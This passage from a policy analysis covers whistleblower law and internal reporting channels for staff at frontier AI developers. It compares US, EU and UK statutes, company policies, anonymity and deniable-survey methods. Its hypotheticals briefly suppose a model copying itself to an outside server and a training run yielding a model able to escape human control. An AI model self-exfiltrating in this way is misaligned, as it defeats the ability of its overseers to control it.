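|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of law | Government agencies, managers, staff who can investigate | Reasonable cause | Damages, reinstatement, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Reasonable cause | Court orders, legal fees |
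| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Breaches of law, substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, public bodies | Reasonable belief | Back pay, reinstatement, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breaches of law, substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, government agencies | Good faith | Back pay, reinstatement, damages |
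| EU directive, with Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, trainees, volunteers | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Reasonable grounds | Vary by country |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including many agency staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer, listed regulators, others on stricter conditions | Reasonable belief | Uncapped compensation, interim pay |
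| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal law, substantial and specific dangers, weak security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### California's two laws

Bullock and Arnold call California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. Under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an employer may not punish an employee for reporting a breach of any federal, state or local law, whether she tells a government agency or someone suitable inside the company. This applies even if reporting such breaches is part of her job, which matters a good deal to safety researchers. The section also protects an employee whom the employer wrongly suspects of reporting a breach.

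The law protects the employee even if she is wrong about what it forbids, as long as her mistake was reasonable. Oddly, this means that an employee who knows the law better can have less protection. If two testers tell a state agency about the same alarming experiment, the law protects the one who reasonably but wrongly thinks it breaks a regulation, but not her colleague, who has checked and knows that no rule forbids it.

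SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has partly closed this gap since January 2026. It protects some reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester who noticed the missing test would probably qualify, but an engineer who keeps the training hardware running probably wouldn't, even if he were the first to see the problem. Contractors don't qualify.

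The danger also has to be very large. Sayidali and colleagues point out that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the danger involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so the law may not protect an employee who believes that a chatbot is driving hundreds of users to hurt themselves, one at a time.

But a covered employee may also report a breach of SB 53 itself. The law forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it penalises developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue if they don't follow their own published safety frameworks. Since these are now breaches of state law, any employee can report them under section 1102.5, whatever their job, so SB 53 probably helps more people than its whistleblower provisions cover.

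Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that if protection depends on whether a company has broken its own policy, the company has a reason to write a weak one. The ban on false statements avoids this problem because it applies no matter how little the company has promised.

SB 53 also requires the larger developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

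### New York and Illinois

Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and it doesn't require that 50 people be at risk. It protects some independent contractors as well as employees. An employee must normally try to tell her employer before going to a public body, unless she has a good reason not to, such as a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence.

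Illinois is a second exception. Its whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold quote, protects disclosures made in the good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Staff reports under the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, seem to be covered only by section 740. The two states' general statutes protect employees who report lawbreaking, and that includes violations of either frontier safety law. These statutes mainly help people who work in New York or Illinois, though, and a researcher in San Francisco can't choose to rely on them.

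### Laws about contracts, secrets and joint action

Several federal laws limit what an employer can do to stop a report, but they don't give most AI staff a general right to speak. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, employees complained about several clauses in OpenAI's agreements that seem to fall under this rule. One banned criticism with no exception for reports to the SEC, according to *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, an appeal from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

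The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. But only the SEC can enforce the rule. An employee who wants to sue for retaliation has to use a separate part of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that this part protects only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation. Someone who follows the usual advice to raise a problem internally first may therefore lose this protection if the company fires her before she reports to the SEC.

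Staff of listed companies can also use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which does protect internal reports of fraud on shareholders. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026. Its staff should gain this protection once the shares are listed. They may still find few frauds to report, because the company told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning makes it hard to argue that Anthropic hid the danger in general, although a false claim about a particular test could still mislead investors.

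Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, passed in 2016, may also protect a tester who needs confidential documents to prove her case. It gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It covers contractors as well as employees. But it doesn't stop an employer from firing them, and it doesn't apply if the conduct was dangerous but legal. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that deal with trade secrets, or they can't recover some damages and legal fees if they later sue.

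Six testers who jointly complain that their company punishes people for honest reports have a fairly good case for protection under the National Labor Relations Act, because that is a complaint about working conditions. Their case is weaker if they object only to the danger to the public. The Act also excludes supervisors and independent contractors, including many of the senior researchers whose names would make a complaint more influential.

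A federal law protecting employees of government contractors could cover staff at several frontier AI developers, which have sold their models to the government. It protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to certain officials, to Congress or to a responsible manager. It is unclear whether a court would apply the law to a danger unconnected with the government's contract. In 2026, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan asked the Senate to take up a bill to expand the contractor protections, according to the Congressional Record.

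### Europe and Britain

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the European Union's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Companies that sell the most capable general models in the EU must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft. An insider who reports that a company has neglected one of these duties may be protected in Europe, even though the same conduct would be lawful in much of the United States.

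The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public interest is in imminent danger. It doesn't protect everyone who contacts a European regulator. If an engineer in San Francisco complains to Brussels, American law will normally decide whether her employer may fire her for it.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its staff depend on the Employment Rights Act 1996. The Act protects a worker who reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, or is likely to be, even if she doesn't identify a broken law. She must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. She can report to her employer, or to a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within that regulator's remit. Britain has no regulator dedicated to frontier AI, so she may struggle to find a suitable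 one.

British law can protect a report to almost anyone else, including a journalist, but the conditions are stricter. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably. In most cases she must also have already told her employer or have a good reason not to, such as a reasonable belief that the employer would punish her or destroy the evidence.

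### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A US Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), would fill the largest gaps in American law. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. The bill would protect two kinds of report.

An "AI security vulnerability" is any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security at OpenAI would probably have met this definition. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could therefore report a danger even if no law forbids it and it threatens fewer than 50 people.

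Current and former employees and independent contractors would qualify. However, the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person in exchange for work. If an evaluator from METR works in Anthropic's offices, METR pays her, so Anthropic apparently wouldn't count as her employer if it shut her out. Someone with a foundation grant for her own project would have a similar problem, since she may not be providing work to the foundation.

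Protected disclosures include those made to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, the person's supervisor and anyone else working for the employer who can investigate or deal with the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not listed.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, which would notify the employer. If the department took more than 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get reinstatement, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she earned $400,000 a year and spent two years without work, the doubled pay alone would come to $1.6 million. It is less clear how a court would treat $2 million in unvested shares that she lost. It might count them as pay and double them, or count them as an ordinary loss, and the two sides might dispute their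 value.

The bill's time limits are confusing. A whistleblower has up to six years to sue, or three from when she learned the key facts, and Legal 500 describes the period for claims as six years. But she can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and those complaints follow the procedures of an aviation safety law with a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress clarifies this, someone who relies on the six years might miss the 90-day deadline and lose her chance to sue.

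No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force a dispute into private arbitration first. But these limits apply only to the rights the bill creates, so a company could still enforce an agreement not to criticise it publicly, as far as other laws allow.

The bill may also fail to protect someone who discloses trade secrets as proof of a danger. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law. Suppose the tester gives a regulator secret design documents to show that a legal model is dangerous. Her employer could argue that the disclosure broke trade-secret law and so was not a lawful act. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

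Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the bill already does most of what a strong law in this area should do. They still propose changes to which reports and people it covers, and to its penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

### What has happened to the bill in Congress

The bill has had support from both parties and outside groups but has made little progress. It went to the Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and 22 organisations wrote to the chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. By late November 2026, no House committee had worked through the text of the companion bill either (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

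In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 reports that the bill was still pending in November, so the attempt failed. Its report doesn't name an objector. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. One was John Kennedy's proposal for an emergency "kill switch", which Rand Paul of Kentucky stopped because he thought Congress should understand the technology better first (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Grassley's bill may have been the other.

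Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Because Congress has to pass that bill, the amendment was probably the protections' best chance of becoming law in 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers were still arguing at the start of December over what the final bill should contain. It was unclear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive.

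Other proposals overlap with Grassley's. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026, also included whistleblower protections. Its sponsors later split it into 11 bills, with its safety rules in a separate FRONTIER Act (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The American Leadership in AI Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced in April, combines more than 20 earlier proposals and includes support for AI whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast reports that this bill hasn't advanced in committee either.

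Some federal proposals could leave insiders with less protection than they have now. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would override SB 53, although it later promised to revise the wording. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. Even if Congress left the state whistleblower laws alone, removing SB 53's ban on false statements would mean Californian staff could no longer report one of the main breaches they can report now. The loss would be small if an equally strict federal duty replaced the ban, because section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law.

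The National Whistleblower Center (2025) and allied groups urged Congress not to override state AI laws for this reason. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, has since proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which doesn't obviously harm a bill with sponsors from both parties. Lieu, who co-sponsors the House version, will join the Democratic leadership.

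### Three disclosures under these laws

Suppose the tester's company tells a California agency that none of its tests found a serious danger from cyberattacks. She knows this is false and tells the state's attorney general. Both California laws should protect her, because a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53. New York, Illinois and Britain would protect a similar report of lawbreaking there. If the company had lied to a federal agency, it would probably have committed a federal crime, and the Grassley bill would also protect her for reporting it. But if the attack the model planned would have done $200 million of damage and injured nobody, the company could argue that its statement didn't concern a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

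Suppose the company, without lying, begins a training run that some of its staff think could produce a model able to escape human control, and no law forbids the run. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect anyone who reports this. SB 53 protects the tester if she can show reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, but it doesn't protect the engineer who runs the hardware. In Europe, protection depends on whether the company has neglected a duty under the AI Act, and those duties are harder to apply to a model that isn't yet on the market.

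New York, Illinois and the Grassley bill would cover the engineer too, if the danger is "substantial and specific". Bullock and Arnold expect this to exclude highly speculative fears about the future. Federal courts have experience with the phrase because a similar rule protects government employees. Teresa Chambers lost her post as chief of the US Park Police after telling a newspaper that she had too few officers. In her case, an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. An engineer who had watched an earlier version of the model copy itself to an outside server would have a good case, and a much stronger one than an engineer who relied on a general argument that advanced AI will be hard to control, even though the second engineer feared a far worse disaster.

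British law raises a similar difficulty, because a tribunal has read "likely" in this part of the Act to mean more likely than not. Someone who thinks a training run has a 10% chance of killing people doesn't think it is likely to in that sense. He could reply that a 10% chance of death already puts people in danger, which seems right in ordinary English, but he might not want to risk his career on that argument.

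In the last case, a contractor who tests models for a Californian developer tells a METR evaluator that the company left an alarming result out of its safety report. Neither California law covers contractors or protects disclosures to outside evaluators. The labor relations act also excludes her. The trade-secret immunity doesn't apply, because the evaluator is neither a government official nor her lawyer. The Grassley bill would cover her as a contractor, but it probably wouldn't protect this conversation unless a court accepted that an evaluator embedded in the company was "working for" it.

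Britain comes closest to protecting the critic, if she counts as a worker there. When a worker reports to an outsider under a procedure her employer has authorised, the law treats the report as if she had made it to the employer. A company that invited its London staff to share concerns with METR might have given them legal protection without intending to.

An American employee who told the evaluator would be little better off than the contractor. She could also tell her manager, and the law would protect that report if it concerned a breach of law. But the company could claim that it fired her only for talking to the evaluator. AI companies have promised outside evaluators much closer contact with their staff, so this gap will affect more people. California passed a law in September 2026 on certifying independent evaluators, but certified evaluators are still not government agencies. Legislators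 could add them to the list of people who may receive a protected disclosure.

### Reasonable belief or proven violation

None of the laws in the table requires an insider to prove that she was right. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the Grassley bill as requiring only good faith. The bill's wording is a little stricter because it requires reasonable grounds for a belief, which an honest person may lack.

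The case for protecting reasonable belief is that insiders often can't get proof. The tester may be sure that her company misled a regulator but doubt she can prove it, since the company holds the documents. Suppose she has a 25% chance of losing $2 million if she reports, and would recover $1.5 million of it if the law protected her. As in the earlier example, reporting is worth $400,000 to her and costs her $50,000 whatever happens. If reasonable belief is enough for protection, her expected loss from retaliation is 25% of $500,000, or $125,000, so she reports.

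If she has protection only when someone proves the violation, and the chance of that is v, her expected loss becomes

25% × ($2,000,000 − v × $1,500,000)

She breaks even at v = 40%. Below that she stays silent, even if she is right about what happened. A rule that required proof would therefore most discourage reports of well-hidden misconduct.

The case against easy protection is that it also attracts false reports. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could make an accusation so that any dismissal looks like retaliation. *Whistleblower Protection*, a 2020 laboratory experiment by the economists Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, compared "belief-based" protection, which was easy to get, with stricter "fact-based" protection. Belief-based protection produced more reports, both truthful and fraudulent. The fraudulent ones gave prosecutors less reason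 to investigate, which made misconduct less risky. Fact-based protection reduced these effects.

A regulator could receive more true reports and yet enforce the law less. Suppose it costs the regulator $20,000 to investigate a report, and each true one it confirms is worth $50,000 to the public. Investigating makes sense if more than 40% of reports are true. When protection is hard to qualify for, the regulator receives 30 true reports and 10 false ones, so 75% are true and it investigates them all. When protection is easy to qualify for, it receives 60 true reports and 100 false ones, so only 37.5% are true. If it can't tell the true reports from the false ones, it does better to investigate none.

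This is a serious argument against protecting every accusation, but it has less force against the laws in the table. An employee who invents a test result doesn't reasonably believe it, so she has no protection if her employer can show that she made it up. A regulator can also choose which reports to investigate by asking for a date, a file name or the names of others who were there, which an honest tester could easily supply and a liar would find risky to invent. And participants in a laboratory experiment, unlike these employees, don't have a reputation to lose in a small field.

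AI makes one part of the problem worse, because a regulator without technical staff may be unable to tell a real danger from a misunderstanding, so even honest mistakes could use up its time. Bullock and Arnold recommended that California set up a secure hotline or office to receive AI disclosures, with procedures for sharing and acting on them. If such an office had staff who could read a safety evaluation, lawmakers could protect disclosures based on reasonable belief without mistaken reports crowding out accurate ones.

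### Why a late remedy may not reduce fear

The example above generously assumed that legal protection would restore three quarters of the tester's loss. Suppose instead that she has a 40% chance of winning $2 million, that the case takes five years, and that her lawyer keeps a third of what she recovers. If she discounts future money at 10% a year, the right to sue is worth about $330,000 to her on the day she is fired, which reduces her loss from $2 million to about $1.67 million. She would then be willing to report at a risk of retaliation below 21%, compared with 17.5% without any protection. If she fears a 50% risk, the law does not change her decision.

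Real cases can take much longer. A jury awarded Trevor Murray about $900,000 in 2017, five years after UBS fired him. In 2025, a year after he won in the Supreme Court, an appeals court threw out the verdict because of a jury instruction and ordered a new trial.

Money may also not make up for what a safety researcher has lost. After five years without access to unreleased models, she would hardly recognise the field when she returned, and a court can't order her old colleagues to trust her.

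Speed would help more than a larger award in some cases. If the tester had a 40% chance of getting her job and shares back within two months, her average loss would fall to roughly $1.2 million, and she would report at any risk below about 29%. Some laws are already meant to provide quick relief. A British employee who applies to a tribunal within seven days of her dismissal can have her pay continued until the full hearing if she seems likely to win. California courts can issue temporary orders before a trial. The Grassley bill borrows its procedures from an aviation law that lets the Labor Department order an employer to reinstate a worker while the employer appeals. That law gives the department 60 days to investigate, but it often takes much longer.

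A law could also lower the risk itself by deterring employers from retaliating. California's penalty of up to $10,000 will hardly worry a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a lawsuit that exposed internal safety discussions might. Workplace injuries fell in American states that banned retaliatory firing, so such laws can apparently change what employers do even when court cases are slow. Staff may not feel any safer for some time, because they don't find out when a manager decides not to fire someone.

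## Internal channels, anonymity and outside help

Some protections don't depend on a court. A company can promise not to retaliate against critics, a reporting system can hide who used it, and outside groups can offer advice, money or a more independent listener. Under the earlier decision rule, these help the tester only if they reduce the chance of retaliation (p) or her loss if it happens (L), or raise the chance that her report achieves something (q).

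Increasing the chance that a report leads to change (q) can encourage reporting as much as reducing the loss from retaliation (L). In the earlier example, reporting was worth $400,000 to her. Suppose $100,000 of that is the value she places on a clear conscience, and the rest comes from a 30% chance of an outcome worth $1 million to her. With $2 million to lose and $50,000 in unavoidable costs, she would report at any risk of retaliation below 17.5%. If somebody promised to cover $500,000 of her loss, she would report at any risk below about 23%. If she were instead just as afraid of retaliation but the company became more likely to act on reports, raising q to 50%, she would report at any risk below 27.5%.

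### What the companies promise

In 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and, ideally, figures on how well they work. OpenAI was then the only one of the six targeted companies with a published policy. In late 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, that it expected to share more soon, and it has since published a policy too.

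Staff at the Future of Life Institute score these policies on 29 features, each from 0 to 10, drawing on international standards and the EU whistleblower directive. They give 0 where they find no information. The table combines the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) with the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The last two columns each show a single feature from the 2026 edition.

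| Company | What outsiders can read | Average, November 2025 | Average, summer 2026 | Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies | Monitoring for retaliation after a case closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Policy on raising concerns | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 | 10 | 0 |
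| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are less precise than they look. Google DeepMind told the institute it had no changes to report since the previous year, yet its score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way reporting, which lets investigators question someone without learning who they are, fell from 10 to 0. The company had given the same answer about anonymity in both surveys, so the graders seem to have read the evidence differently the second time.

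Keeping a policy private can also help its score, because graders who can't read the text rely largely on the company's survey answers. In November 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind both claimed broad protection for staff who go to outsiders, including journalists, after internal channels fail, and both scored 10. By the following summer Anthropic had published its policy on breaches of its safety framework and scored 0 on this point, while Google DeepMind still scored 10. Anthropic's general whistleblowing policy, which covers breaches of the law and of company standards, remains private and may contain the missing protection, but the comparison suggests that a survey answer is weak evidence of what a policy contains.

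The details matter more to the tester than the averages. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies explicitly cover misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public, and OpenAI did not tick that box in either survey. A tester at OpenAI might still be able to describe the missing test as a breach of the safety framework or as pressure to suppress a concern, both of which the company did tick. But she would have to find the right category herself, and might worry that an investigator would disagree.

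A critic needs to be able to report to someone who wasn't involved in the decision she objects to. OpenAI and Google got full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while Anthropic and Meta got no marks. Meta is developing a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk. Every report would eventually reach its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Staff could report anonymously, but a tester who objects to a release may well be objecting to a decision that one of those two people made.

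Some recent changes should help. Anthropic has added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach its safety framework, so those who are unsure no longer have to choose between filing a formal complaint and staying silent. This would help most if they could ask anonymously. OpenAI had no deadlines for handling reports in 2025. It now says it acknowledges them within seven days and gives updates within 30, which is consistent with the monthly updates that California's SB 53 has required since January. A prompt reply shows employees that somebody has read their report, though it doesn't make retaliation less likely.

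The written rules on retaliation are mostly broad. OpenAI told the institute that its ban covers dismissal, demotion, bad reviews, pay cuts and harassment. The survey form also listed exclusion from meetings and blacklisting within the industry, which OpenAI didn't mention in its answer. A general ban on retaliation might cover both, but a policy that named them would be more reassuring to staff who expect to be sidelined rather than dismissed.

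### Whether staff use and trust the channels

A company can write an excellent whistleblowing policy and ignore it. To judge whether a policy works, outsiders would need to know how many reports the company receives, how many are anonymous, how many lead to a change, and what happened to the people who made them. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its 2026 index a score of 0 for measuring this. It names Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen as large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

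Ten reports in a year could mean that a company has few problems or that its staff don't trust the channel. The trend in the share of reports made anonymously would be more informative. If the total rose while that share fell from 80% to 40%, staff would probably be less afraid than before, because more of them were willing to give their names.

No company received credit for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation ends. This is a serious gap, because a stalled promotion or a loss of access may come months after a complaint, when the investigation has closed. A company could compare the pay, reviews and access of each person who reported a concern with those of similar colleagues 12 months later. This would cost little because the company already holds the data, and managers who knew about the check would have a reason not to retaliate.

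The institute also suggests a staff survey in which at least 70% agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". No frontier developer appears to have published one. A company that reached 70% might still have a problem, because the other 30% could include most of the people who had seen something worth reporting.

The companies' treatment of critics is better evidence than their policies, though it can be hard to interpret. Meta's average more than doubled between the two editions, while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who had written a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she had signed. A Meta employee with doubts about a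 model would probably learn more from her case than from the whistleblowing policy. But an accusation of retaliation isn't proof of it. A British judge dismissed all the claims of Victoria Woodall, a Google sales employee who said the company made her redundant for reporting a manager.

A reader of OpenAI's average scores would similarly have had no warning of its dispute with the three safety researchers. In July 2026 the institute reported no known retaliation incidents at the company since mid-2025, although it noted Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal. Three months later OpenAI fired the researchers. The company's score of 0 for protecting reports to outside safety bodies would have been a better clue than the averages.

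A channel also has to reach someone with the power to act, or it leaves q unchanged. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive whose job resembled that of a chief risk officer, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The Future of Life Institute adds that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A confidential channel that ends with the same executives who decided to leave out the test will probably achieve nothing.

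### How many people could have written the report

Anonymity is meant to lower p. How far it does so depends on the anonymity set, which is everyone who could have written the report, as far as someone trying to identify the author can tell. An unsigned report hides its author well if 200 employees knew about the problem, but if only three knew, each has a one-in-three chance of being the author before anyone starts looking. Suspicion is also rarely equal. If one of the three has complained before, and her manager thinks she is ten times as likely to have written the report as either of the others, he will be 83% sure it was her, which is more certainty than he needs to leave her out of a meeting.

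Each detail in an anonymous report can reduce the number of people who could have written it. Perhaps 200 people know that the company tested the model for cyberattacks, 40 know that one test went badly, and six know that the safety report left it out. A tester who reports the omission can hide their identity by leaving out details, but a vague report is less likely to achieve anything.

Suppose her company picks a suspect at random from the people who could have written the report, and has a 60% chance of punishing that person. If six people could have written it, her risk is 10%, and on the figures above, a report that names the test leaves her $150,000 better off on average. If only three people could have written it, her risk is 20% and the same report leaves her $50,000 worse off, so she won't send it. She could instead write that "some safety results are missing", which 60 people could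 have written. That lowers her risk to 1%, and even if it also lowers the chance of success from 30% to 10%, the vague report still leaves her $130,000 better off. So when only three people could have written the specific report, she sends the vague one, which will probably fail, even though she knows enough to write a much better one.

The company in this example punishes someone 60% of the time, no matter how many people could have written the report. Anonymity protects the tester mostly by shifting the risk to her colleagues. She may see that as a drawback, and her colleagues may resent whoever wrote the report.

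The recipient of a report can often do more than its author to widen the set of people who could have sent it. If a regulator asks one company about one missing test, the executives will know that someone talked. The regulator can avoid this by asking every developer, every quarter, for a list of all the dangerous-capability tests they ran on their latest models. The tester can then tell the regulator which line to check. Waiting also helps, because more people hear about the test each month, but a warning about a model that is already on sale may be too urgent to delay.

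### Reports that the author can deny

Another approach is to let anyone plausibly deny having complained. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel have studied how an organisation can learn from reports when the accused might punish whoever made them. If the organisation acts only when someone complains, the accused can infer from any action that someone did. Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that the organisation has to make the link between complaints and action less predictable.

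An organisation can ask everyone the same question and deliberately change some of the answers. Suppose an AI company asks 1,000 employees whether they have seen anyone withhold a safety result, and 50 of them (5%) say yes. A computer records every "yes" correctly but changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". That turns 190 of the 950 "no" answers into false reports, so the records show 240 "yes" answers, or 24%.

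Only 50 of those 240 people actually reported anything, so the chance that a flagged person did is about 21%. To punish all 50, a manager would have to punish nearly four people who reported nothing for each one who did. Anyone he confronted could say that the computer must have changed her answer.

The company can still work out how common the problem is. If t is the true share of people who said yes, the records will on average flag

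t + 20% × (1 − t)

of the staff. Setting this equal to 24% gives t = (24% − 20%) / 80% = 5%. The company learns the rate without learning who is behind it. If it asks which team the problem is in, it can also compare teams, as long as they are fairly large.

With 1,000 employees, luck in the random changes could move the estimate by about three percentage points either way. The company can avoid most of this error by choosing exactly 200 people in advance and recording a "yes" for them whatever they answer. If 40 of the other 800 say yes, the estimate is again 5%, but the error is now less than one point. However, anyone who sees the list of 200 can tell which answers are real, so the company's managers shouldn't hold it.

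Laura Boudreau and colleagues tried random recording of this kind in phone surveys at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Workers reported considerably more physical and sexual harassment than when interviewers asked them directly. This is encouraging because the procedure changed what workers were willing to say, even though it was somewhat strange and they had to trust it.

The result may not carry over to AI companies. A standard question can cover harassment, and the victim knows what happened to her. But many safety concerns are specific and technical, and a "yes" doesn't tell anyone, for example, which test is missing. AI staff might also suspect that their employer had kept the original answers, and they would know how easily it could. An outside body that ran the survey and destroyed the originals would be more credible.

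The method also works poorly when very few people know a secret. If the company asks the six testers and one truly reports, the records will on average flag her and one innocent colleague. That narrows the suspects from six to two, so she would have been safer with an ordinary unsigned note. Deniable reporting works best for finding out whether a problem is company-wide, such as managers discouraging bad news. Once the company knows that 5% of its staff have seen someone withhold a result, it can start a general audit without singling anyone out.

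### Lawyers, funds and sealed deposits

Outside groups can't stop a company from firing someone, so most of what they offer lowers L or raises q. A lawyer is most useful before the tester reports, because her legal protection can depend on whom she tells, in what order and with which documents, and she can't change these afterwards. A good lawyer might also direct her to an agency with the power to act, but legal advice won't make her harder to identify.

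A defence fund pays legal fees or living costs after retaliation. A payment of $200,000 would raise the highest risk that the tester with $2 million at stake would accept only from 17.5% to about 19%. For a junior researcher at a nonprofit who stands to lose $250,000, it would cover four fifths of the loss. A modest fund would therefore do more for evaluators' staff and grantees, whom the law often protects least, than for wealthy employees of frontier developers. A fund reduces fear only if people can count on it when they decide whether to speak up, which they can't do if it decides after the dismissal whether a case deserves support.

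AIWI, Psst.org and The Signals Network are nonprofits that support whistleblowers, and AIWI works specifically with people in AI. They can help an insider find a lawyer, judge whether a concern is serious, and choose a recipient. But their staff have their own views. Psst.org's Amber Scorah and AIWI's Karl Koch co-wrote the October commentary that treated the OpenAI firings as punishment. An adviser who thinks the public needs more whistleblowers may underestimate how much speaking out would harm this one, so the tester should ask for advice on staying silent as well as on speaking. Her contract may also forbid her to give a nonprofit confidential details, but she can first describe the problem in general terms and leave the documents for a lawyer.

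Psst.org also offers a secure place to deposit information, which lets an insider record what she knows before deciding what to do with it. A deposit service could solve the problem described earlier, in which six testers would all be safe if four of them spoke, but each stays silent because she expects the others to. Each tester could deposit a sealed report with instructions to release it only when at least three others have deposited matching reports. A tester who is alone has risked very little, because nobody at the company hears about her report. If four testers deposit matching reports, the service releases all four together.

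This arrangement works only if somebody can recognise that two differently worded reports describe the same problem, so the operator must be able to read them or the authors must agree on labels. An urgent warning could stay unopened until a fourth author files a report. A suspicious manager could also deposit three false reports about the missing test to find out who files the fourth. The operator can prevent that by checking that each author is real, but then it holds a list of names that a hacker might steal or a court might demand.

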